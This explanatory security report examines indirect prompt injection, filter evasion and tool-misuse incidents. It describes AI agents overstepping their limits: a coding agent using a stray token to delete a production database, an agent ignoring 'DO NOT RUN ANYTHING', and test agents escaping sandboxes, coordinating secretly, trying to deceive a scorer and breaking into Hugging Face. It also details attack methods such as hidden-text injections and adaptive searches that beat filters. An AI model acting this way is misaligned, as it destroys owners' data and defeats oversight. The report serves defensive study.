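In an earlier case, EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security showed in June 2025 that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's internal data without running any code. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the email as background material, and the email's instructions made it put confidential data into the address of an image. The user's browser sent the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Microsoft's filter missed the email because the attacker had worded it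 as advice to a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

### How common hidden instructions are

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers. To find out what real attackers do, Google's security teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote the same phrases.

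Many of the genuine injections were harmless too. Some site owners jokingly told visiting AI systems to change their tone, and others asked them to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which could tie up an unattended agent until something cut it off. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several would have deleted all the files on a user's machine if an agent had obeyed. The Google researchers thought the deletion command they examined was unlikely to succeed.

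The number of malicious injections Google detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so this could mean 32 more pages or 3,200 more. The search left out most social media and any page behind a login, and it could find only injections that contained a familiar phrase.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes examples from live websites. One gives step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another contains a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder. Others look more like jokes. Sewani classifies an instruction to answer with a poem about corn as an attack that denies service to the user, but the website owner may have just been having fun with AI visitors. The evidence for all ten examples is text on a page, with no record of an agent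 obeying it.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Several sites use the same template, which Sewani sees as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a published example would also produce that similarity.

More recent reports describe prompt injections aimed at payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October, Barracuda, which sells email security, described phishing emails with one lure for the human recipient and another for the assistant that summarises the mailbox. In one of its examples, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, hidden text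 in an invoice email told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary.

The invoice example closely resembles the line of white type in the building firm's email, except that a person would read the summary before paying. Barracuda did not estimate how widespread the campaign it described was. A low rate on the public web would not mean the building firm was safe, because an attacker can email a chosen target instead of waiting for an agent to visit a web page.

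### How often the attacks work

An attack that rarely succeeds can still get through if it is tried often enough. In a public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, more than 500 people tried to hijack agents for $20,000 in prizes. In one challenge, a defence called MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode switched on, and 0.4% of submissions succeeded. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, by the formula used earlier for rare triggers. The competition and the researchers' automated search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. Participants beat all 29, while the search beat 69% of them within 800 attempts.

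Some attacks need only one attempt against the victim. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a program wrote one email for each of 56 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false note, did not mention it and later acted on it. This happened in 87.5% of runs with the open-source agent OpenClaw on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% with an agent built with Anthropic's tools on Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may resist the attack better.

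In those runs, OpenClaw worked in the background without a user reading along. Attacks generally succeeded less often when a user could see the agent's reply, so unattended operation favoured the attacker. However, the test began with the email already in the inbox, and a spam filter might have stopped some of the messages earlier. Crude instructions to save something and not mention it mostly failed, like the plain instruction in the Manus test.

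Results can be worse still when an agent has no protection. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which Gibney used ordinary web formatting to hide an instruction in an email. The instruction misled the unguarded summariser every time. This is a useful warning against connecting an unprotected model to a mailbox, but the test doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against products with safeguards.

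### Testing the filters

An *input filter* checks each text before the agent acts on it and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It is attractive because a company can add it without changing the agent.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, including four such filters. They argued that a real attacker would study a defence and adapt to it, whereas developers often test only a fixed list of known attacks. They therefore built an automated search that adapted to each defence. A language model proposed an injection, the software tried it on the protected agent, and another model scored the result. The first model then used the scores to improve its most promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per case.

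The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were as follows. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed.

| Filter | Success of standard attack | Success of adapted attack | Median tries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
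| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard did best, stopping every standard attack, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's work or the attacks. When the search succeeded, it usually took only a few dozen tries. Combining several filters did not stop the adapted attacks.

OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini resisted better. Without a filter, the standard attack never worked on it, but the adapted attack worked in 75% of cases. A company that relied on a fixed list and ran only the standard test would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

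The filters failed largely because the successful texts did not look like attacks. Many read like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires a certain file to be deleted whenever a meeting moves. A person who knew the company might find this odd, but a filter processes only the text. Blocking every note about a policy would also block much of a company's normal correspondence.

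The MELON defence runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a request only to summarise the material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, even without a description of how the defence worked. When the researchers supplied one, the search found texts that told the agent to behave normally during a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

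### Whether real attackers could do the same

The search had advantages that a criminal might lack, since it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try and could keep trying. Someone who emails the building firm's agent sees neither the score nor, in most cases, the agent's response. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, and they did not try to measure how hard this would be for an ordinary criminal.

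But an attacker can practise on another copy of the filter or agent. Anyone can download some of these filters, and many agents are open source or available by subscription. The program in the July 2026 test learned on a copy of a personal agent, without contacting the victim, and then produced a finished email in a single attempt. An agent with private instructions and unusual tools would be harder to copy, which gives its owner some protection until those details leak.

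Filters may still be useful against the crude text with familiar phrases that researchers have mostly found on the web so far. Nasr and colleagues also recommend them as one limited part of a broader defence. Filters are much less useful when someone has a reason to target a particular company, as a thief does when the company's agent can make payments.

Some later work has only partly met the demand for adaptive tests. Ruan and colleagues, for example, limited their adaptive tests to direct prompt injection.

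### The arithmetic of an unsupervised filter

Even a filter far better than those in the table has trouble when it runs for months without supervision. Suppose a large company's agent reads 10,000 documents a day, 10 of which contain an attack, and the filter misses 1% of attacks. Over 30 days it faces 300 attacks, and the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A better filter delays the first success but does not rule it out.

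| Share of attacks missed | Chance that at least one gets through in 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 31% |

The calculation assumes that attacks are independent, but real ones are not. If an attacker sends the same email every day, the filter will probably block it every day or miss it every day. An attacker who can tell which wording worked will reuse it, so the first success may lead to many more. A company that attracts only clumsy attackers will do better than the table suggests.

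False alarms cause trouble sooner. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents, it blocks about 50 of them a day along with the 10 attacks, so five out of six blocked documents are harmless. In an attended system, someone could sort through those 60 documents in about an hour, but in an unattended one they pile up. After 30 days the filter has held back about 1,500 harmless documents, and if these are invoices, the suppliers are still waiting to be paid.

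The owner could make the filter less strict, but then it would miss more attacks. The filter could also add a warning instead of blocking the text, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A false alarm then does little harm, but the model may ignore the warning.

Google and Forcepoint both found that the phrases that give away an injection also appear in articles about injections. If a filter blocked every document containing them, an agent that helps a security team would lose access to reports its users need. A filter can look for further signs, such as hidden text or text that addresses an AI directly, but Sewani thinks this analysis is hard to do at scale.

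One form of input validation removes anything a human reader would not see, such as white text on a white background, comments in a page's code and zero-width characters, without having to judge its intent. Barracuda recommends doing this before content reaches an AI system. It would have removed nine of Forcepoint's ten examples, since only the command to delete backups was in plain view. The filter takes little computing power and rarely discards anything a person would miss. But attackers hide text mainly to keep people from seeing it, so if no person is going to read the email, they can write the instruction in ordinary black type, and the filter will leave it in place.

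### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Filters are meant to keep hostile text away from the model. The alternative is to assume that some will get through and to prevent it from determining the agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes the plan, which sets out the tool calls and their order, as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The reading model receives the emails and web pages but has no tools. It can return only the information the plan specifies, such as an amount or a date.

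The interpreter then runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may see it. If the plan combines two values, the result keeps both sets of labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's security rules and blocks the call if it would break one.

In the building firm's case, the owner asks the agent to pay invoices that match an order. The planning model writes a program that gets the amount and order number from the email, looks up the order, compares the amounts and, if they match, pays the account listed in the supplier register. Only the reading model processes the merchant's invoice with its line of white type. The line may alter that model's output, but the model cannot call the bank. If it returns a false amount, the amount won't match the order and the program won't make a payment.

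If the plan instead takes the account number from the invoice, the number is labeled as coming from an outside email. A rule that allows payments only to accounts from the register then blocks the transfer. The interpreter applies this rule regardless of how suspicious the invoice looks, so an attacker gains nothing by trying 800 different wordings.

This is more precise than ordinary sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that lets an agent send email. Because email is allowed, an injection can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can check whether that data may go to that recipient.

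CaMeL prevents agents from completing some tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. This 7-point drop is much smaller than the 35-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Protect AI and PIGuard filters, although the comparison is rough because the two teams used different tests.

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or other defences that fix the plan first, because in most of the chosen cases the injected text could not affect the plan and their attack was bound to fail. They added that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Five of them had also worked on CaMeL, so a determined attempt by outsiders to break it would be useful.

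### What CaMeL cannot protect

CaMeL works best when the user's request already determines the steps, as it does for paying invoices. But many email tasks can't be planned before reading the message. If the owner says "deal with whatever the accountant asks for", the right actions depend on the accountant's email. Either the planning model reads that email, which exposes it to prompt injection again, or the agent leaves the job undone.

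A fixed plan also can't ensure that the data is true. If a thief has already changed the account number in the supplier register, the system will fetch the changed number, the label will show a trusted source and the bank will pay. Labels can't prevent a misleading summary either. In Barracuda's invoice example, the assistant produced text, as it was supposed to. The harm comes when a person, or another agent that trusts the summary, acts on the false task. A label on the summary would help only if the next system kept it and had a rule for handling it.

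Someone also has to write the rules. Rules that are too loose allow harmful calls, and rules that are too strict block legitimate ones. When a user is present, the software can ask the user about a doubtful call, at the risk of approval fatigue. In unattended operation it has to refuse such calls, so tasks that depend on calls the rules don't cover don't get done.

The interpreter may have weaknesses of its own. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, such as errors that can send the program down a different path. It proposes a simpler, purpose-built language with limited loops and only simple conditions. Plans written in it would be easier to check but could express fewer tasks.

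Finally, CaMeL's protection depends on the plan itself being sound. Suppose the owner asks the agent to tidy up old supplier files and the planning model writes a program that deletes the current ones. Every value in that program comes from a trusted source and is labeled that way, so the interpreter will delete the files unless a separate rule protects them.

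## Tool misuse: the PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent did this with a single request, and no attacker was involved. Most of the details come from the founder, Jer Crane, who published an account on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, later gave its own version. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events but differ on the access rights and the backups.

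### From a staging task to an empty volume

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. Customers use the *production* copy.

During the task, the agent found a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at Railway. To do so, it needed an API token, a long password that lets a program send commands to a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

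The agent then used curl, an ordinary program for sending web requests, to send Railway one command containing the token, the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway also kept the volume's backups on it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which would barely have given someone watching the screen time to read the command. He also says he had alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. If he counted from the deletion, detection was quick compared with the other cases, but it still took up to about 67 times as long as the deletion itself.

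Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

### How much data came back

Crane wrote in his first post that the newest backup he could use was three months old, so the records of every booking and new customer since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

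On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Nobody independent seems to have checked this. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* calls the missing months permanently lost, and Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover them. Both reports closely follow Crane's first post, so they probably describe the situation before Railway found another copy.

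The recovery took two to three days. TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* says Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour, but that hour can't have started at the deletion, because Crane still had no answer after 30 hours.

Crane believed the newer backups had disappeared with the volume, as Railway's documentation warned they would. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another location. He does not say which copy the engineers used.

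Other Railway customers could not count on the same help. In *Delete Databse Recovery*, a customer named jakesorkin asked Railway to restore a database, and an employee replied that the company offers no recovery service for databases of that type. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, another customer, shkumbin, received an automated reply that Railway reserves its own recovery tools for catastrophic events. PocketOS therefore got its data back through an exceptional effort, and the attention Crane's post attracted may have helped.

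Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises protection against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls the reply a written confession and treats it as testimony.

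The agent's explanation is weak evidence of its reasons. A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by continuing its input. By then the input included the project's rules and a question about why the agent had deleted the volume, so an apology for guessing was a likely continuation whether or not it described the process that produced the command. The model has no reliable record of that process.

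Some of the agent's statements are still useful because a programmer can check them against the log. With or without the apology, the log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the call and whether anyone had asked for a deletion.

The reply also applies the rule it quotes too broadly. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, the program that stores a code project's history, unless the user asks for them. The agent had sent a web request to Railway, so software that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the request. A broader rule in the model's input might not have helped either. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice, and that the services an agent calls have to enforce the limits. The sequence of events supports him on this point, whether or not the confession is reliable.

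### What the token allowed and what the user authorised

Railway's software checked whether the token was valid and whether it allowed the deletion. It had no information showing that PocketOS had created the token for managing domains, or that the agent's task concerned staging. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account, so the call was permitted even though the user had authorised only work on staging.

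Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have created a weaker token. Crane says that every Railway token has full rights. Abdelwahab says that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but admits that the process for creating tokens did not make this obvious. These limits control where a token works. The only detailed limits he mentions on what a token can do apply to outside applications that act on a user's behalf. A token restricted to staging should therefore not have worked in production, but a production token created to manage domains could probably still have deleted data there.

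The deletion is tool misuse because Railway accepted the call as valid. It also involves privilege escalation, because the agent gained access to production with a credential that nobody had given it for the task. If PocketOS had used narrow, short-lived credentials, the agent would have had less access to misuse.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports instead that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". That instruction would have authorised some deletions, and the agent's mistake would have been choosing the wrong target. Crane's own post contains no such instruction, and it is the better source for what his company asked the agent to do.

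### Three other deletions

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, lost his production database to a command he had approved. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to mix up real resources with ones that were safe to delete.

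The work produced duplicate resources, and Grigorev asked Claude to remove them. Claude suggested Terraform's "destroy" command, and he agreed. According to the developer site BestHub, the command deleted the duplicates along with the production database, its network and the servers around it. The daily backups also seemed to be gone. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which raised his bill by about 10%. AWS found a hidden copy and restored the database within 24 hours, including a table with 1,943,200 rows.

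The reported loss of 48,218 files in September 2026 was slower and may have been permanent. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair tasks, and it completed ten correctly. The last was to rebuild a test copy of his project. The developer had told the agent not to touch the originals, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. The test copy contained 614 Windows *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk. When the agent emptied the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions into the live project.

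In 103 seconds it removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which belonged to the test copy. The agent then told the developer that it had broken something. He had no remote copy, and the deletion had also destroyed much of the project's git history, which was on the same computer. Claude Code's undo function covers changes made with its own editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the whole account depends on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The numbers are therefore less certain than those for the other two cases.

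The agent therefore deleted about 470 live files a second. If something had stopped it after 30 seconds, roughly 34,000 files would have survived, assuming a steady rate. At PocketOS, one call did all the damage, so nothing could have stopped the deletion halfway.

In all three cases, the owner lost access to both the original data and the backups they relied on. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data because their hosting companies had other copies that the agents' commands did not destroy, but the developer with the junctions had no hosting company to keep another copy.

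Crane also mentions a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down running programs. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Software restrictions can therefore fail too, but the company can find and fix the bug, whereas it cannot guarantee that a model will follow a written instruction.

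### Fixed rules on calls and arguments

The simplest form of tool permissioning is a fixed rule that software applies to every call before executing it. *Progent*, a 2025 system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule allows or forbids the agent's use of a tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as the building firm's £2,000 limit on payments. The model can propose any call, but the software executes only those that satisfy the rules.

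In its developers' tests, *Progent* greatly reduced the success of prompt injection on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work. In those tests, an outsider tries to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, so the results don't show how often rules would stop an overeager agent whose harmful action looks like part of the job, as at PocketOS.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the same separation between proposing and executing into the software that runs an agent. It offers no formal guarantee of safety. When an action is irreversible, the software is designed to "fail closed", which means it refuses a call if it cannot establish that the call is allowed.

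Claude Code also has fixed rules. According to the unofficial guide claudefa.st, it applies the user's "allow" and "deny" rules before any other check, so a denied command never reaches the second model. When auto mode starts, it drops very broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits every shell command.

A rule against a destructive operation has to cover the operation itself, however the agent performs it. In the PocketOS case, that operation was a request to delete a Railway volume. A ban on "rm -rf", the usual shell command for deleting a folder and its contents, would not have prevented it, because the agent used curl. Banning curl would also block harmless downloads, and the agent could still send the same request from a short Python script.

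A command's arguments can also be misleading. In the September case, the agent had to delete files in the test copy, so a rule that checked only the folder's name would have approved the deletion. To catch the problem, the software would have needed to follow each junction to its real location. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blamed another loss on a "variable collision". A command that contains a variable can look safe even when the variable points to the wrong folder.

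A limit on quantity avoids some of these difficulties because the software only has to count. With a limit of 10,000 files in the September deletion, the agent could still have removed the 7,300 files in the test copy, and at least 38,000 live files would have survived. A limit of 500 would have saved more live files but also blocked the legitimate cleanup. Neither limit would have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted a single volume.

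Fixed rules take almost no computing time to run, because they only require comparing a call with a list. Most of the work is in writing the rules and revising them whenever the agent's job changes.

### How readily people approve

A company could require a person's approval for every call that no fixed rule covers, but an experiment published in August 2026 suggests that many approvers would let dangerous commands through. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code. Willison explains that partway through each session, an outside company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

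According to the programming site Hyrax, 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's checking model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed the same.

The testers were probably less careful than owners would be, because the files at risk were not their own. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes did not change.

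Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that ordinary users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% the company reported in March.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes before it starts work, according to Hyrax. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve single requests by reflex. Another explanation is that plans need changing more often because they involve choices on which the user has a preference. In either case, a person can review a plan before leaving an agent to work overnight. However, a plan would probably not have included the PocketOS deletion, because the agent turned to it only after running into the credential mismatch.

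Grigorev's approval failed because the automation no longer had an accurate record of which resources were live. Fatigue had little to do with it, and he teaches Terraform and knew what "destroy" does. In an interview with Rootly, a company that sells tools for handling outages (*Hey Claude, where's my database?*), he puts more weight on limiting what an agent can access than on blocking every dangerous command.

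### A second model that approves or blocks

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the tired human approver with a second model. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that it works in two stages to save time. First, a fast and deliberately too strict filter gives a one-token verdict. If the filter flags a tool call, the model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision.

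The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The blog gu-log (2026) gives the results for each stage:

| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |

In another test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%, according to BestHub. They add one short model call for each action that needs checking, plus a longer one for about 850 of every 10,000 ordinary calls.

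If an agent makes 1,000 such calls a night, a check with a 0.4% false-block rate would wrongly block about four of them. A false block may only delay the agent, because it then looks for another way to do the work. But an overreaching agent can also try another way after it is blocked. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be about 53%. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row exists for this situation, though the chance of success within three attempts would still be 43%.

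Auto mode might well have stopped the PocketOS call. According to gu-log, it has more than 20 default rules, which cover destroying data and crossing a trust boundary that by default includes only the current git project. The user's messages would have mentioned staging but not deletion. Even so, the 17% miss rate comes from real cases of this general kind, in which an agent did more than the user had asked. A miss rate anywhere near that is too high for the model to be the only safeguard against an action that can destroy a company's records in one call.

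### Delayed deletion and separate backups

The service that stores the data can also limit the harm, whatever the agent or its owner does. After the incident, Railway changed its API so that every deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case on its website. Railway now also delays deleting backups. Under the time condition, this raises the time to harm from nine seconds to two days, without requiring software to judge the agent's intent.

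Delayed deletion has almost no false alarms, because it blocks nothing. It does use extra storage, about 2% more for a company that deletes 1% of its data each day. It also delays deletions that someone wants done immediately, such as the removal of a customer's records after a privacy request.

A delayed deletion would still have cut off PocketOS's customers on Friday afternoon, because the application cannot use a volume that is waiting for deletion. But Crane could have restored the data himself within minutes of noticing.

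A 48-hour recovery window is rather short for unattended operation. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the data has been unrecoverable since Sunday afternoon. One Railway customer deleted a project in May 2026, and in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, an employee explains that the 48-hour window had closed and the project could not be recovered. A seven-day window would cover a weekend and most public holidays, and in the example above it would require about 7% more storage.

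The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes how another customer, docrocket-mad, erased data with a command inside the database. The volume still existed, so Railway had no volume deletion to reverse. An agent that overwrites every price in a table with zero would cause the same problem.

A separate backup also protects against these losses if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. With daily backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day's bookings instead of appearing to lose three months of them. The backup needs to be in another account or with another company, because PocketOS's token gave access to everything in its Railway account. For the developer in the September case, a copy of the project on a remote server would have been enough, as long as the agent did not have permission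 to erase the copy's history.

Backups restore data but cannot reverse effects outside the database. The building firm could restore its payment records from last night's copy, but the money would still be in the wrong account. Limits on payments and emails therefore have to apply before the tool call runs.

### A rule set for the PocketOS task

The following rules would let an agent repair a staging environment without approval for each step. The software around the agent enforces them, so they do not depend on the model following instructions.

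| Rule | Effect on the April deletion | Harmless work it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent may read and change files only in the folder for this task. | Would have hidden the token if its file was elsewhere | Copying a working setting from another project |
| 2. The agent may contact Railway only through one tool, which uses a token for staging. Shell commands cannot reach Railway. | Would have stopped the call | Sending a one-off request to investigate a fault |
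| 3. That tool may read staging's settings and logs, change its settings and restart it. It refuses all other operations. | Would have stopped the same deletion if the agent had tried it through the tool | Deleting an empty test volume or adding a test domain |
| 4. The agent may make at most 20 changes in one run. | None, because one call did the damage | Correcting 30 settings after a change of name |
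| 5. If no rule allows a call, the software refuses and records it. | Would have stopped the call even if nobody had thought of deletion | Any new kind of work until someone adds a rule |

Rule 2 would have stopped the actual call, because the agent sent it from the shell with curl. Railway already offers agents a connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. At PocketOS, the agent also had a shell and found a token on the disk, so it could have bypassed the safer connection.

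Rule 1 might not have kept the agent from reading the token. Crane says the token was in a file unrelated to the task but doesn't say where that file was. If it was in the same project folder, the agent could still have read the token, and only the other rules would have stopped the agent from using it.

PocketOS might want to relax rule 3 so that the agent could delete staging volumes. The call in April identified the volume only by its ID, which does not show whether it belongs to staging or production. Before approving a deletion, the tool would therefore have to query Railway for the environments that use the volume, and refuse if they include production. This would add a request to each deletion but let the agent clean up its own test volumes.

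With the rules as written, the agent might not have been able to fix the credential mismatch. In that case, it would have recorded the refused call and left the task unfinished on Friday afternoon, and a programmer would have had to replace the credential on Monday. A weekend's delay would do little harm in a staging environment that no customer uses.

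## Privilege escalation: the OpenAI test agents that entered Hugging Face

The agent at PocketOS used one key that nobody had given it for its task. In July 2026, about 700 agents in a security test at OpenAI used other people's keys on a far larger scale and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No attacker directed them. On 20 July, nine days after they got in, OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission nearly eight weeks earlier.

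### The test and the shared package store

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent receives a program with a specified weakness and has to exploit that weakness to obtain a secret string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes without a direct connection to the internet. They could reach a package store, a shared service that supplied ordinary software libraries. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure what the models could do without them.

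Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's trials, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They describe how agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the package store and began leaving messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

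Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary of its technical timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and much of this effort therefore went into deceiving a check that did not exist.

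The agents' instructions prohibited every method except exploiting the specified weakness. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but went ahead despite the written rule, as also happened at PocketOS.

### The rights gained at each stage

The dates below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's report. Port scanning means trying many network addresses to see which services respond.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Rights the agents gained |
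|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier runs reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices around the same time | Access to the public internet |
| 26 June | Agents take over the package store | Administrator rights on the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports port scanning, but the test continues | Within two days, the ability to run their own commands on the store |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing | None; OpenAI withdraws the earlier rights |
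| 8 and 9 July | New agents reach the internet | Internet access, full control of the machine beneath a sandbox, and a base on an outside server |
| 10 July | Agents find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | Write access to users' accounts |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th | Code running on 41 production workers, administrator-level control of one group of servers, and access to private code and the company network |
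| 13 July | Agents take over OpenAI's rebuilt package store | Administrator rights on the store |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | None |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert and begins stopping the runs | Administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its own agents and informs Hugging Face | None |

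The intrusion's start date depends on what counts as part of it. Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' work on the outside server. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave 11 July as the start, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. For the time condition, the best starting point is 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first returned confidential settings to an agent.

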